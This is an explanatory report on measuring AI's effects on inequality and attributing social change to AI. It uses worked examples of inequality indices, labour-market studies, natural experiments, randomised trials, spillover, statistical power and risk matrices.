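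An AI system's effect on inequality in society can differ from how equally it treats groups in its decisions. If a job-search assistant shortlists older jobseekers less often, but only one employer in fifty uses its lists, employment among older people hardly changes. If the assistant instead shortlists every group at the same rate, but only people with a good internet connection at home can use it properly, the gap between those people and everyone else grows.

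### When inequality is unjust

Inequality can be measured, but judging it unjust requires a principle of justice. In a hypothetical society, three people earn 20, 50 and 110 thousand euros a year. After AI spreads, their incomes become 30, 30 and 120 thousand. The total is still 180 thousand, but the middle earner has lost 20 thousand and the other two have gained 10 thousand each. This pattern is plausible if AI mainly replaces mid-level office work.

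| Principle | What it holds | Verdict on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | People should have equal shares unless there is a good reason for a difference | Unclear: the gap between top and bottom is 90 both times, but two people are now at the bottom |
| Priority to the worst off | A gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it | Better, if the priority is strong enough to outweigh the middle earner's loss |
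| Sufficiency | Everyone should have enough, and differences above that level matter little | Better if 25 is enough, since nobody is now below it; worse if 40 is enough, since two people fall short instead of one |
| Desert | People should get what they merit, for example through effort or contribution | Impossible to judge from incomes alone |

An assessor who reports only that "inequality rose" has usually applied one of these principles without naming it.

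### Three measures

The selection-rate ratio is a disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the most advantaged group's. The 80% rule applies to this ratio. In the earlier hypothetical example, the assistant shortlisted 42% of women and 50% of men, so the ratio was 0.84.

Very different gaps between groups can produce the same ratio. If the assistant shortlisted 4.2% of women and 5% of men, the ratio would still be 0.84, but the difference would shrink from 8 percentage points to 0.8. The ratio can also look reassuring when nearly everyone is shortlisted. If the assistant shortlisted 98% of women and 99% of men, the ratio would be 0.99, yet women would be rejected at twice the rate of men. Assessors should therefore publish both groups' rates alongside the ratio.

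The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a whole population shares something, such as income. For n people with incomes y and a mean income of m, it adds up the differences between every pair of people, counting each pair in both directions:

G = Σ |yᵢ − yⱼ| ÷ (2n²m)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person in a large population has everything. Before AI spread in the invented society, the three differences between people's incomes were 30, 60 and 90. Afterwards they were 0, 90 and 90. Both sets add up to 180, or 360 when each pair is counted twice, so the Gini is 360 ÷ (2 × 9 × 60) = 0.333 both before and after.

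The Atkinson index, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, requires the assessor to state how much inequality matters:

A = 1 − (1/m) × [(1/n) × Σ y^(1−e)]^(1/(1−e))

Here e is the aversion to inequality. It can be any positive number except 1, which has a separate formula. The higher e is, the more an extra euro for a poor person counts relative to one for a richer person. At e = 0.5, a euro for someone with an income of 30 counts twice as much as a euro for someone with an income of 120. At e = 2, it counts 16 times as much.

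After the change, at e = 2, the average of 1/30, 1/30 and 1/120 is 0.025. Its inverse is 40, so the index is 1 − 40/60 = 0.333. The 40 means that an assessor with this aversion to inequality would consider the actual distribution no better than one in which everyone earned 40.

| Measure | Before (20, 50, 110) | After (30, 30, 120) | What happened to inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.333 | 0.333 | No change |
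| Atkinson, e = 0.5 | 0.101 | 0.111 | It rose |
| Atkinson, e = 2 | 0.368 | 0.333 | It fell |

The incomes are the same in every row, so more data could not settle which row is right. The middle earner's loss of 20 outweighs the poorest person's gain of 10 until e reaches just under 1.2, above which the gain matters more. An assessor should calculate the index for several values of e and publish the value at which the conclusion changes, so that readers can apply their own view.

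All inequality indices also depend on who is included in the data. If the person earning 20 loses their job and disappears from the wage records, the Gini for the remaining two workers is 0.19, and inequality seems to have fallen sharply. Including that person with an income of zero gives a Gini of 0.46.

### Bias scores and who gets selected

Many tests of bias in language models compare the average scores a model gives to different groups, rather than the groups' selection rates. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (first circulated as *The Mismeasure of Man and Models*), Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) tested whether such comparisons predict who is selected.

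In the study, ten language models judged CVs for four jobs. GPT-3.5 had written six CVs of varying strength for each job, and the researchers added names that suggested a sex and one of four ethnic groups. In each simulated round, one candidate from each of the eight combinations of sex and ethnicity competed for a fixed number of places, which went to the highest scorers. In another task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries.

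The gap in average scores predicted the gap in selection rates well for the essays, with a correlation of 0.89, but not for the CVs, where the correlation was 0.13, which the researchers treat as none. They think this is because the CV scores were skewed, with more extreme values, while the essay scores were more evenly spread.

Comparing groups' average scores can miss bias in who gets selected. Suppose three younger applicants score 90, 60 and 60, and three older applicants each score 70, so both groups average 70. If an employer interviews only the top scorer, that person is younger. If it interviews the top four, they include all three older applicants but only one younger applicant.

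Cyberey and colleagues recommend the rank-biserial correlation. It pairs each candidate in one group with each candidate in the other, then subtracts the share of pairs in which the first group's candidate ranks lower from the share in which that candidate ranks higher. Its correlation with the selection gap was 0.86 for CVs and 0.94 for essays, though some correlation is expected because the ranking also determines who is selected. In the invented example, the younger group's candidate ranks higher in three of the nine pairs and lower in six, giving a score of −0.33. This score correctly suggests that the younger group is at a disadvantage when there are four places, but it is misleading when there is one. An employment service that knows how many people employers interview would do better to simulate the shortlists.

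The choice of measure matters when a buyer compares products. In the CV task, the common measures often ranked models with larger selection gaps as fairer. The models in the study, including Llama 2, are now obsolete, so the results don't show how biased current systems are. But the problem with averages applies to any model that ranks people for a limited number of places.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) observed that researchers rarely benchmarked real-world disparities. It proposed comparing how well a model performs for different groups, which is easier and might predict later harm. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still notes that allocation has historically lacked standard benchmarks. According to that review, most researchers ask a model to make decisions and compare the outcomes between groups. This is better than reporting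 average scores, but the decisions are simulated.

### Young workers and AI

Employment records show what happened to real workers, though not necessarily why. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, at firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

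Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15% in data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, and the researchers found no sign that more young people were losing jobs they already had. Base pay changed little. Young people's employment declined most in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, not in jobs where they mainly use it as a helper. Total employment in the sample still grew by about 6%, and employment of all 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because less exposed jobs expanded.

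There are good reasons not to attribute the whole 19% to AI. In a regression on firms tracked from 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halved this to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, a remaining gap that could be due to chance. Education might be a rival explanation, for instance if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared. It might also be part of how AI affects jobs, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches. The data are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

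Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position rose by about 13 points and has since fallen by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 took these occupations below where they were before it.

The difference from national data is more worrying. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 in a large government survey, where it could be due to chance. The payroll sample has more large firms and more exposed occupations than the economy as a whole. The 19% figure is therefore a warning sign from one large set of employers but a poor estimate for the country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal.

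Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, examined whether workers and firms in Denmark that adopted AI fared differently from those that did not. They surveyed workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations, including software developers, teachers and office clerks. The latest round, in late 2024, drew 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and used difference-in-differences to compare how outcomes changed for adopters and for similar non-adopters.

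A study of chatbot use in Denmark found no average effect on earnings or hours, with enough precision to rule out effects larger than 2%. This held even for daily users. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

About 17% of chatbot users in workplaces that promoted the tools reported entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but they were too few to affect average earnings.

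These studies conflict less than they seem to. The Danish records stop 18 months before the American ones, and the June edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) describes a shift over the past year from conversations with Claude towards long tasks that Claude carries out by itself. The studies also make different comparisons, the American one between occupations and the Danish one between firms. If every employer in an occupation hires fewer beginners because they all expect AI to improve, the American study will show a decline but the Danish one won't, since adopters and non-adopters will have changed in the same way. If something other than AI hurt young people in office jobs, it would look like an effect of AI only in the American study. The Danish result is good evidence that early adoption by individual firms didn't cause the decline, but it doesn't rule out that AI caused it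 in some other way.

Neither result measures injustice. An average effect of zero on earnings could hide gains for some people and equal losses for others. The American payroll data show fewer young people in exposed jobs, but not whether those who missed out found other work, went back to university or moved in with their parents. Someone who gives priority to the worst off would need to know this, because a graduate who settles for a slightly less attractive job is much better off than one with no income. To find out, researchers would have to link employment records to household incomes and include people without jobs.

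### Will AI widen or narrow pay gaps?

Evidence on pay is mixed. Earnings in highly exposed American occupations rose after ChatGPT's release, according to *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025). Exposed occupations already tend to pay well, so the rise could widen the pay gap between occupations.

AI might also help less educated people catch up. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide et al., 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI reduced the productivity gap between people with more and less education. The underlying difference in skill remained and showed in a follow-up exercise without AI. More equal productivity also doesn't guarantee more equal pay, since employers may keep the gains or employ fewer people.

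The direction of the effect may even reverse. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) uses a mathematical model in which workers can do each task themselves or hand it to a machine. In many cases, inequality falls and then rises as the technology improves. For example, a machine that writes better than weak writers but worse than strong ones helps only the weak writers. Once it writes better than everyone, people's pay depends on their other skills, which may be less evenly spread. A fall in inequality in the first years of AI would therefore be a poor basis for predicting the next ten years.

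### Access across countries

People can also miss out on AI's benefits because they don't use it. The Economic Index compares countries by dividing each one's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) puts Denmark at 2.1, which means its share of Claude use is about twice its share of that population. An earlier edition put Singapore at 4.6, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2.

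Total use gives a different impression from use per person. India accounted for 5.8% of all Claude use in November 2025, second only to the United States, according to a country brief by Anthropic. The total might matter to someone deciding where to open an office, but the per-person figure is more relevant to fairness. Even the per-person figure doesn't show differences within India, where the brief describes adoption as concentrated.

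The Gini coefficient can measure inequality in access as well as income. Across American states, the Gini for Claude use per person fell from 0.37 to 0.32 between August and November 2025, and Anthropic estimated that states could reach equal use in two to five years. Using data to February 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate to five to nine years in its March report. Use became slightly more unequal across countries, as the 20 with the highest use per person increased their share of the population-adjusted total from 45% to 48%.

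A country with 1% higher income per person has about 0.7% higher Claude use per person, so one that is twice as rich would have roughly 60% higher use. Anthropic concludes that income explains uneven adoption well, but *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes this. The 0.7% figure can't resolve the disagreement because it measures how steeply use rises with income, not how closely individual countries follow the pattern. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) also reports that income alone doesn't explain the gaps. Among more than 70 countries with high ChatGPT use, some use three times as much of its advanced reasoning per person as others.

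Both companies sell AI and have a commercial reason to present low use as a problem. Their figures cover only their own products. A low value for Claude might mean that people prefer a Chinese model, that Claude works badly in their language, that they can't afford it or that they don't want it. Only some of these would be unjust, and surveying non-users about their reasons would help distinguish them. The Claude figures also count conversations, so a few heavy users can make a country look better served than it is.

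Unequal access matters more if early users keep pulling ahead. People who had used Claude for at least six months had a higher share of successful conversations than newer users, and a difference of about four percentage points remained after Anthropic controlled for the task, model, country and type of use. The longer-term users may have learned from experience, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. This measure of success is fairly weak because Claude itself rated the conversations.

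Country figures can't show gaps between groups either. Women made up only 12% of the 9,700 users whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their activity in 2026. Their share of all users may differ, because people chose whether to respond and the analysis left out infrequent users. Women in the sample handed over whole tasks to Claude less often than men, even in similar occupations. If delegating to AI leads to better pay, men could benefit more than women even if equal numbers of each used it.

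### What distribution figures leave out

A fair distribution can come from an unfair procedure. Suppose two offices of the employment service each shortlist 45% of older and 45% of younger jobseekers, so both have a selection-rate ratio of 1. One office publishes its criteria and corrects mistakes within a week, while the other never explains its decisions and ignores complaints. Jobseekers at the second office have a grievance that the ratio doesn't measure. The service could look for such problems by recording how many people received a reason they understood, how many appealed and how long corrections took.

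People can also receive a fair share without recognition, which means being treated as someone whose life and contribution count. The assistant might get a 58-year-old as many interviews as anyone else while labelling her "low potential" in a file that every caseworker reads. A higher income wouldn't make up for that label, and many people would find it insulting to suggest that it could. The dignity questionnaire described earlier would be more likely to detect this harm than any index of income.

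Finally, figures on income and jobs don't show who controls the system. Suppose ten regional employment services of equal size each buy ranking software from a different company. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of market concentration, is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, here 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If all ten services switch to the same supplier, the index rises to 1. Jobseekers' incomes may stay the same, but one company can now change how every region ranks people.

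Even this index measures only market share. A small supplier may have more power over a service locked into a ten-year contract than a large supplier has over a service that can inspect the ranking rules and leave at a month's notice. An assessor would have to read the contracts and ask who can change the rules, who can refuse a change, and whether jobseekers have any say.

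## Attributing a change in society to AI

Surveys, text comparisons and income figures can show that a society has changed. To find out whether AI caused the change, an assessor also needs an estimate of what would have happened without AI (the counterfactual), because the effect of AI is the difference between that and what actually happened.

### Two trends in call centres

Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after not falling in any earlier quarter since 2009. The decline coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

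Contact centres and related business services in the Philippines are still growing. They added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employ 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

These figures are compatible, since employment can rise in one country while the world total falls, but neither measures the effect of AI. If a slump in outsourcing would have cut call-centre jobs by 5% anyway, chatbots explain almost none of the worldwide decline. If the Philippine industry would have added 100,000 workers without AI (an invented figure), then AI kept it from adding 40,000 more jobs in a year of growth. The economist J.C. Punongbayan, who wrote the Straits Times article, points out that hiring might have been stronger without automation. He also thinks American proposals to discourage offshoring could make clients postpone expansion, which would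 look like an effect of AI in the totals.

AI may even have caused some of the growth. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across countries more easily when language is less of an obstacle. If AI helps an American company move its call centre to Manila, it removes jobs in the United States and adds them in the Philippines. The Philippines would then be a poor guide to what would have happened without AI.

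Revelio Labs comes closer to showing what would have happened without AI by comparing call centres with other office work in the same middle-income countries. Employment in the two moved together before ChatGPT's release, but afterwards it stalled or shrank in call centres while it kept growing in other office work. A general slump in office jobs therefore can't explain the difference, but another change that affected only call centres could, such as customers switching to apps.

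### Ways to estimate the counterfactual

Researchers have several ways to estimate what they can't observe, and each relies on an assumption.

| Design | Source of the comparison | Main assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual randomised trial | A lottery gives some people access | One person's access doesn't affect anyone else | People without access feel the effects too |
| Trial by town or school | A lottery gives some places access | Effects stay within each place | People talk across boundaries, or there are too few places |
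| Staggered rollout | Places that don't have the system yet | The order has nothing to do with where outcomes were heading | Places in trouble adopt first |
| Natural experiment | An outside event gives or removes access | The event matters only because it changes access | People get round it, or something else happens that week |
| Interrupted time series | The same place's earlier trend | The trend would have continued | Adoption is gradual, or a recession begins |
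| Process tracing | Detailed evidence from one case | Rival explanations would leave different evidence | Nobody kept the records |
| Simulation | A computer model run with and without AI | People behave as the model assumes | One wrong assumption changes the result |

### A comparison between offices

Suppose the invented employment service introduces its assistant in some offices and surveys jobseekers at every office before the launch and a year later. The figures are made up.

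| | Trust the service, before | Trust the service, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with the assistant | 62% | 55% | −7 points |
| Other offices | 61% | 58% | −3 points |

A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in the first group: −7 − (−3) = −4 points. It assumes that the first group would have had the same 3-point fall anyway. Nobody can directly check this assumption, known as parallel trends, because it concerns something that didn't happen.

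Managers may have given the assistant first to the offices with the longest queues, where trust was already falling two points a year faster than elsewhere. Assessors can check for this in data from earlier years. If trust would have kept falling faster in those offices without the assistant, the assistant's effect is only −2 points. The assistant may also have affected trust in the other offices. If news reports about it caused one point of their fall, the true effect is −5 points.

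The estimate of −4 points is also subject to sampling error. With 1,000 people in each of the four surveys, its margin of error is about six points, so the assistant may have had no effect. The margin would be about two points with 10,000 people in each survey.

Staggered rollouts can produce a subtler error. Suppose trust falls by two points in each of an office's first two years with the assistant, and nothing else changes. The northern office starts in 2027 and the southern one in 2028. During 2028 trust falls by two points in both, so comparing them gives an estimated effect of zero. The southern office should be compared only with offices that haven't started. Choosing the order by lottery also helps, because early adopters tend to differ from late ones in ways that affect the outcome.

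If every office received the assistant on the same day, the service could use an interrupted time series. Had trust been falling by one point a year, the service would expect 61% and find 55%, an apparent effect of −6 points. But that figure would include any effect of a recession that year. The service could also use a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries' services whose trust followed the same path before the launch. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, warns that the assumptions behind all these designs are most credible for short-term effects, which is a serious limitation when harms build up over years.

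### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban in late April. The ban was sudden and unrelated to how Italian programmers were working, which made it a promising natural experiment. Researchers compared Italians' activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with activity in neighbouring or similar countries.

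Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) released the first analysis within weeks, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied a longer period.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
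| Users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Two working days before and after | Four working days before and after | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban, four weeks after |
| Main result of losing ChatGPT | Software releases down by about 50% | No clear overall change in output | Productivity down by 6.4% |

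The 50% reduction was small in absolute terms. On a typical day only about 2.4% of the users in question released anything, and the ban reduced that by 1.2 percentage points. The result applied only to users who listed an organisation on their profile, and the other measures of output showed no clear change.

The two later studies have conflicting results for beginners. In the 2024 analysis, less experienced users became slightly more productive without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer had to deal with its mistakes. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners had gained the most productivity from having it, and argue that a few days are too short to judge software development, which moves through cycles of design, coding and testing. That is a good reason to study a longer period, but doing so also gives other differences between countries more time to affect the results.

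Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis with false dates for the ban and mostly found no effect, as expected if the ban caused the original result. They also repeated it without each comparison country in turn. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but the ban didn't cut off all access to AI. Italians' searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped after the announcement, and other tools such as GitHub Copilot remained available. The ban therefore shows what happened when programmers lost easy access to one tool for a month. Effects on a society that adopts AI over many years could be quite different.

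An assessor who uses a natural experiment should choose the outcomes, period and comparison group before seeing the results, and report the results for every outcome. Otherwise, the assessor can too easily settle on the most striking result.

### The Facebook experiments

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems because they assign access at random. The largest precedent for measuring societal effects this way is a set of studies of social media during the 2020 American election. One of them, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay off for one week, so that both groups experienced leaving.

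Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly online. The effects on polarisation, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were all close to zero, with narrow margins of error. A related experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced 23,377 users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes.

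These are good estimates of what happens when a few volunteers change their habits for a few weeks, but they are weaker evidence of Facebook's effect on a country. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares such studies to asking long-time users of a language-learning app to stop for a week. The users would forget very little of the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. A later experiment on the platform X supports this argument, since it found an effect on people who switched to the algorithmic feed but none on people who switched away from it.

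Participants who left Facebook still talked to friends who used it and still read newspapers that competed for attention on it, because everyone else stayed. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that removing many users, or the whole platform, could have broader effects.

### When people without access are affected

Spillover occurs when one person's access to a system affects someone else. Felton compares the problem to a badly ventilated building full of smokers. If one resident quits, her lungs improve only a little because she still breathes her neighbours' smoke. She would benefit much more if they all quit.

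To express this in symbols, let Y(a, b) be a person's outcome, where a is 1 if that person has the system and b is 1 if everyone else has it. Felton distinguishes two effects:

Local effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

Global effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

An individual trial with few participants estimates something close to the local effect. Questions about society usually concern the global one.

Suppose the employment service gives the assistant to a random half of the jobseekers in every office. In this example, with invented figures, trust in the service falls from 62% to 55% among those who have the assistant. Among the others, who hear their friends' stories and notice that caseworkers have less time, it falls to 56%. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of −1 point, although the assistant has lowered trust by seven points in the first group and six in the second.

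Spillover can also make a benefit look too large. Suppose employers interview 100 out of 1,000 applicants, however good the letters are. In a trial that gives half the applicants the assistant, 60 of those 500 get an interview (12%), compared with 40 of the other 500 (8%). If everyone then gets the assistant, employers still interview 100 people, so the rate is 10% for all, the same as before anyone had it.

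Researchers have measured large spillovers. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes a 2010 experiment with 61 million Facebook users that tested messages encouraging them to vote. The messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and indirectly led another 280,000 to vote through the influence of friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed over four fifths of the additional votes.

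Trials that randomise whole towns, schools or offices, like the 40-office trial described earlier, capture more of the spillover. The service could go further by randomising twice. It would first randomly assign each office to give the assistant to none, half or all of its jobseekers, then randomly choose who gets it in the "half" offices. Comparing jobseekers without the assistant in those offices with jobseekers in the "none" offices would show the spillover directly.

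Felton cites a recent group trial of leaving social media that suggests larger effects per person when groups leave together, but only about a third of the other group members left. Group trials can also miss effects that extend beyond any one town. If newspapers across the country change what they publish because of AI, readers in every group see the same changes.

### Small effects on many people

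A shift of one percentage point among 50 million adults is 500,000 people. If that many stopped trusting an employment service or a court, it would matter, yet most studies would fail to detect the change.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For two groups in which shares p₁ and p₂ give a certain answer, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

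n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a fall from 50% to 49%, the study needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4999 ÷ 0.0001, or about 39,000 people per group. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power). With 1,000 people per group, that chance would be only about 7%. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

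Trials that assign whole offices to groups need even more people, because people at the same office tend to resemble each other. If the service surveyed 50 people per office and their answers had a correlation of 0.02 (an invented but modest value), it would need about twice as many people, or roughly 1,550 offices in each group. A service with 40 offices can't detect a one-point change this way.

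The Facebook experiments show how small real effects can be. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025) found that leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar trial during the 2022 French election and, by combining its result with earlier ones, estimates an effect of 0.05 on wellbeing. If wellbeing follows a bell curve, a shift of that size lifts about 2% of people above the old midpoint, or about a million people in a country of 50 million adults.

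A study that finds "no significant effect" should therefore report the range of effects it can't rule out. A range from −5 to +4 points gives little evidence about whether harm occurred, but a range from −0.3 to +0.2 rules out anything as large as the one-point fall. A bigger sample narrows the range but doesn't correct bias. If distrustful people are slightly more likely to drop out of one group, the estimate will be biased even in a study of 80,000 people.

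### Explaining a change that has already happened

Trials estimate the effects of a cause, whereas attribution often means finding the causes of a change that has already occurred. Felton illustrates the difference with a heart patient who has an operation and survives. A trial can show that the operation improves the odds of survival, but this patient might have lived without it. Felton knows of no formal method for dividing a population-wide trend among its causes, and suggests that researchers assess rival explanations informally for now.

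Process tracing makes this more systematic. Investigators work out what evidence each explanation would leave behind, then look for it. If unexplained rankings had reduced trust in the employment service, jobseekers who lost trust should at least know that the service ranks people. If most of them have never heard of the ranking, that explanation is unlikely. If phone records show that caseworkers stopped calling employers in the week the assistant was introduced, the assistant becomes a much more likely cause.

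The same approach could help with call centres. Revelio Labs says TP, a large operator, wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. This shows a motive, but the savings may not come from replacing staff. Better evidence would be company records showing that chatbots took over certain types of call and that the teams handling those calls then shrank.

Simulation can explore effects that no trial lasts long enough to observe. The service could model 10,000 jobseekers whose ranking drops with each month out of work, and compare ten simulated years with and without the ranking. The model might show a small initial disadvantage growing into long-term unemployment. But if the service assumes that employers interview only the top ten candidates when many read further down the list, the model will exaggerate the harm. Simulation is most useful for identifying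 which assumptions most affect the results, so that researchers can check them.

Felton recommends combining methods with different weaknesses, as do Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Ten surveys without a comparison group all share one flaw, so their agreement adds little. Staffing records, a comparison between occupations, and a trial that gives a chatbot to randomly chosen phone queues would be more convincing together, because each would have to be wrong for a different reason. For call centres, the existing evidence makes it plausible that AI contributed to the worldwide fall of 5.3%, but it can't show how much.

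### Chains of systems

The discussion so far has treated "the assistant" as a single cause, but in practice several companies' products may contribute to one decision. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" for the way components influence each other along a chain of such products.

In one hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service then classifies the case as a crisis, the company's server adds a crisis plan, and a language model writes a response to match. The employee's momentary stress leads to a formal report at work. Each component may have done what its developer intended, so testing them separately could easily miss the problem. Testing the whole chatbot might reveal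 the bad outcome but not its source.

The example shows how such a harm could arise but doesn't measure how often it does. It also shows why causes are hard to trace, since each company usually sees only its own part of the process. Suppose employers put the invented employment service's ranked lists through their own filtering software. These made-up figures show how many interviews older jobseekers get.

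| Service's ranking | Employers' filter | Interviews per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 10 |
| On | Off | 9 |
| Off | On | 8 |
| On | On | 5 |

Together the two systems eliminate five interviews. The ranking's developer can truthfully claim that the ranking alone eliminates only one, and the filter's developer that the filter alone eliminates two. That leaves two interviews unexplained, because the systems' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. But switching off only the ranking now would restore three interviews, and switching off only the filter would restore four, which adds up to more than the total loss.

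One way to divide the loss is to use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each system's contribution over every order in which the systems could have been introduced. The ranking removes one interview if it comes first and three if it comes second, an average of two. The filter removes two if it comes first and four if it comes second, an average of three. These shares add up to the total loss of five interviews.

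The Shapley value divides an effect among the systems that contributed to it, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. The filter's developer may have had no way of knowing about the ranking, while the service may have known about both and done nothing. Someone deciding which system to switch off should use the figures of three and four, since those are the numbers of interviews that jobseekers would get back. The method also becomes impractical for long chains, because ten systems have 1,024 possible combinations.

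### The data that attribution requires

To estimate any of these effects, assessors need to know who had access to which version of a system, where, and from what date. They also need data on outcomes before the launch, which nobody can collect afterwards, and on outcomes for people who never used the system. For many public systems, such records don't exist. For a cascade, assessors also need logs that follow a case from one component to the next, including any scores the components exchanged.

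The Facebook studies are an example of good access. Meta linked participants' survey answers to their activity on its platforms, and the researchers matched participants to public voting records and campaign donations, so they didn't have to rely on participants to remember whether they had voted. Some participants agreed to let the researchers track their use of other apps. The academics registered their plan before the data were available and had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta could not block publication.

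Even that access covered only one company's platforms. The employment service could write similar terms into its contract with the assistant's developer, but it has no contract with the companies that sell filters to employers. Without those companies' records, it could compare interviews before and after it changed its own ranking, but it couldn't tell how much of the remaining gap came from the filters and how much from employers' own choices.

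## Weighing harms and setting thresholds

Even if the employment service knew exactly how many interviews older jobseekers lost because of its ranking, it would still have to decide whether that loss was worse than a fall in trust or the disappearance of a regional style of writing. It would also need to know when any of these harms was bad enough to justify switching the assistant off.

### Risk matrices

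Assessors usually weigh harms with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. They typically rate each harm from 1 to 5 on both, multiply the two ratings and address the highest-scoring harms first. In an example from *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1% and 5 means a chance above 90%. Severity runs from mild inconvenience to a death or more than $10 million in damage.

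A matrix is quick to fill in and easy to read, but multiplying the ratings is misleading. Like the dignity scores described earlier, the ratings are ordinal, so they rank harms without showing how far apart they are. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) illustrates this with a car and a plane that both leak oil.

| | Car | Plane |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each leak | 0.5 litres (rating 2) | 100 litres (rating 4) |
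| Frequency | Every week (rating 3) | Every six months (rating 1) |
| Score | 6 | 4 |
| Oil leaked in a year | 26 litres | 200 litres |

The car scores higher than the plane, although the plane leaks almost eight times as much. (Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres, but half a litre a week comes to 26 litres a year.) The scores also depend on arbitrary labels. If assessors numbered the four leak sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, their order would stay the same, but the plane would score 8, which is higher than the car's score.

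Krisper recommends using real quantities, such as litres per leak and leaks per year. This works for lost interviews, which can be counted, but trust and dignity have no comparable unit. Assessors can still place harms to trust and dignity on the grid to start a discussion, as long as they don't multiply the ratings.

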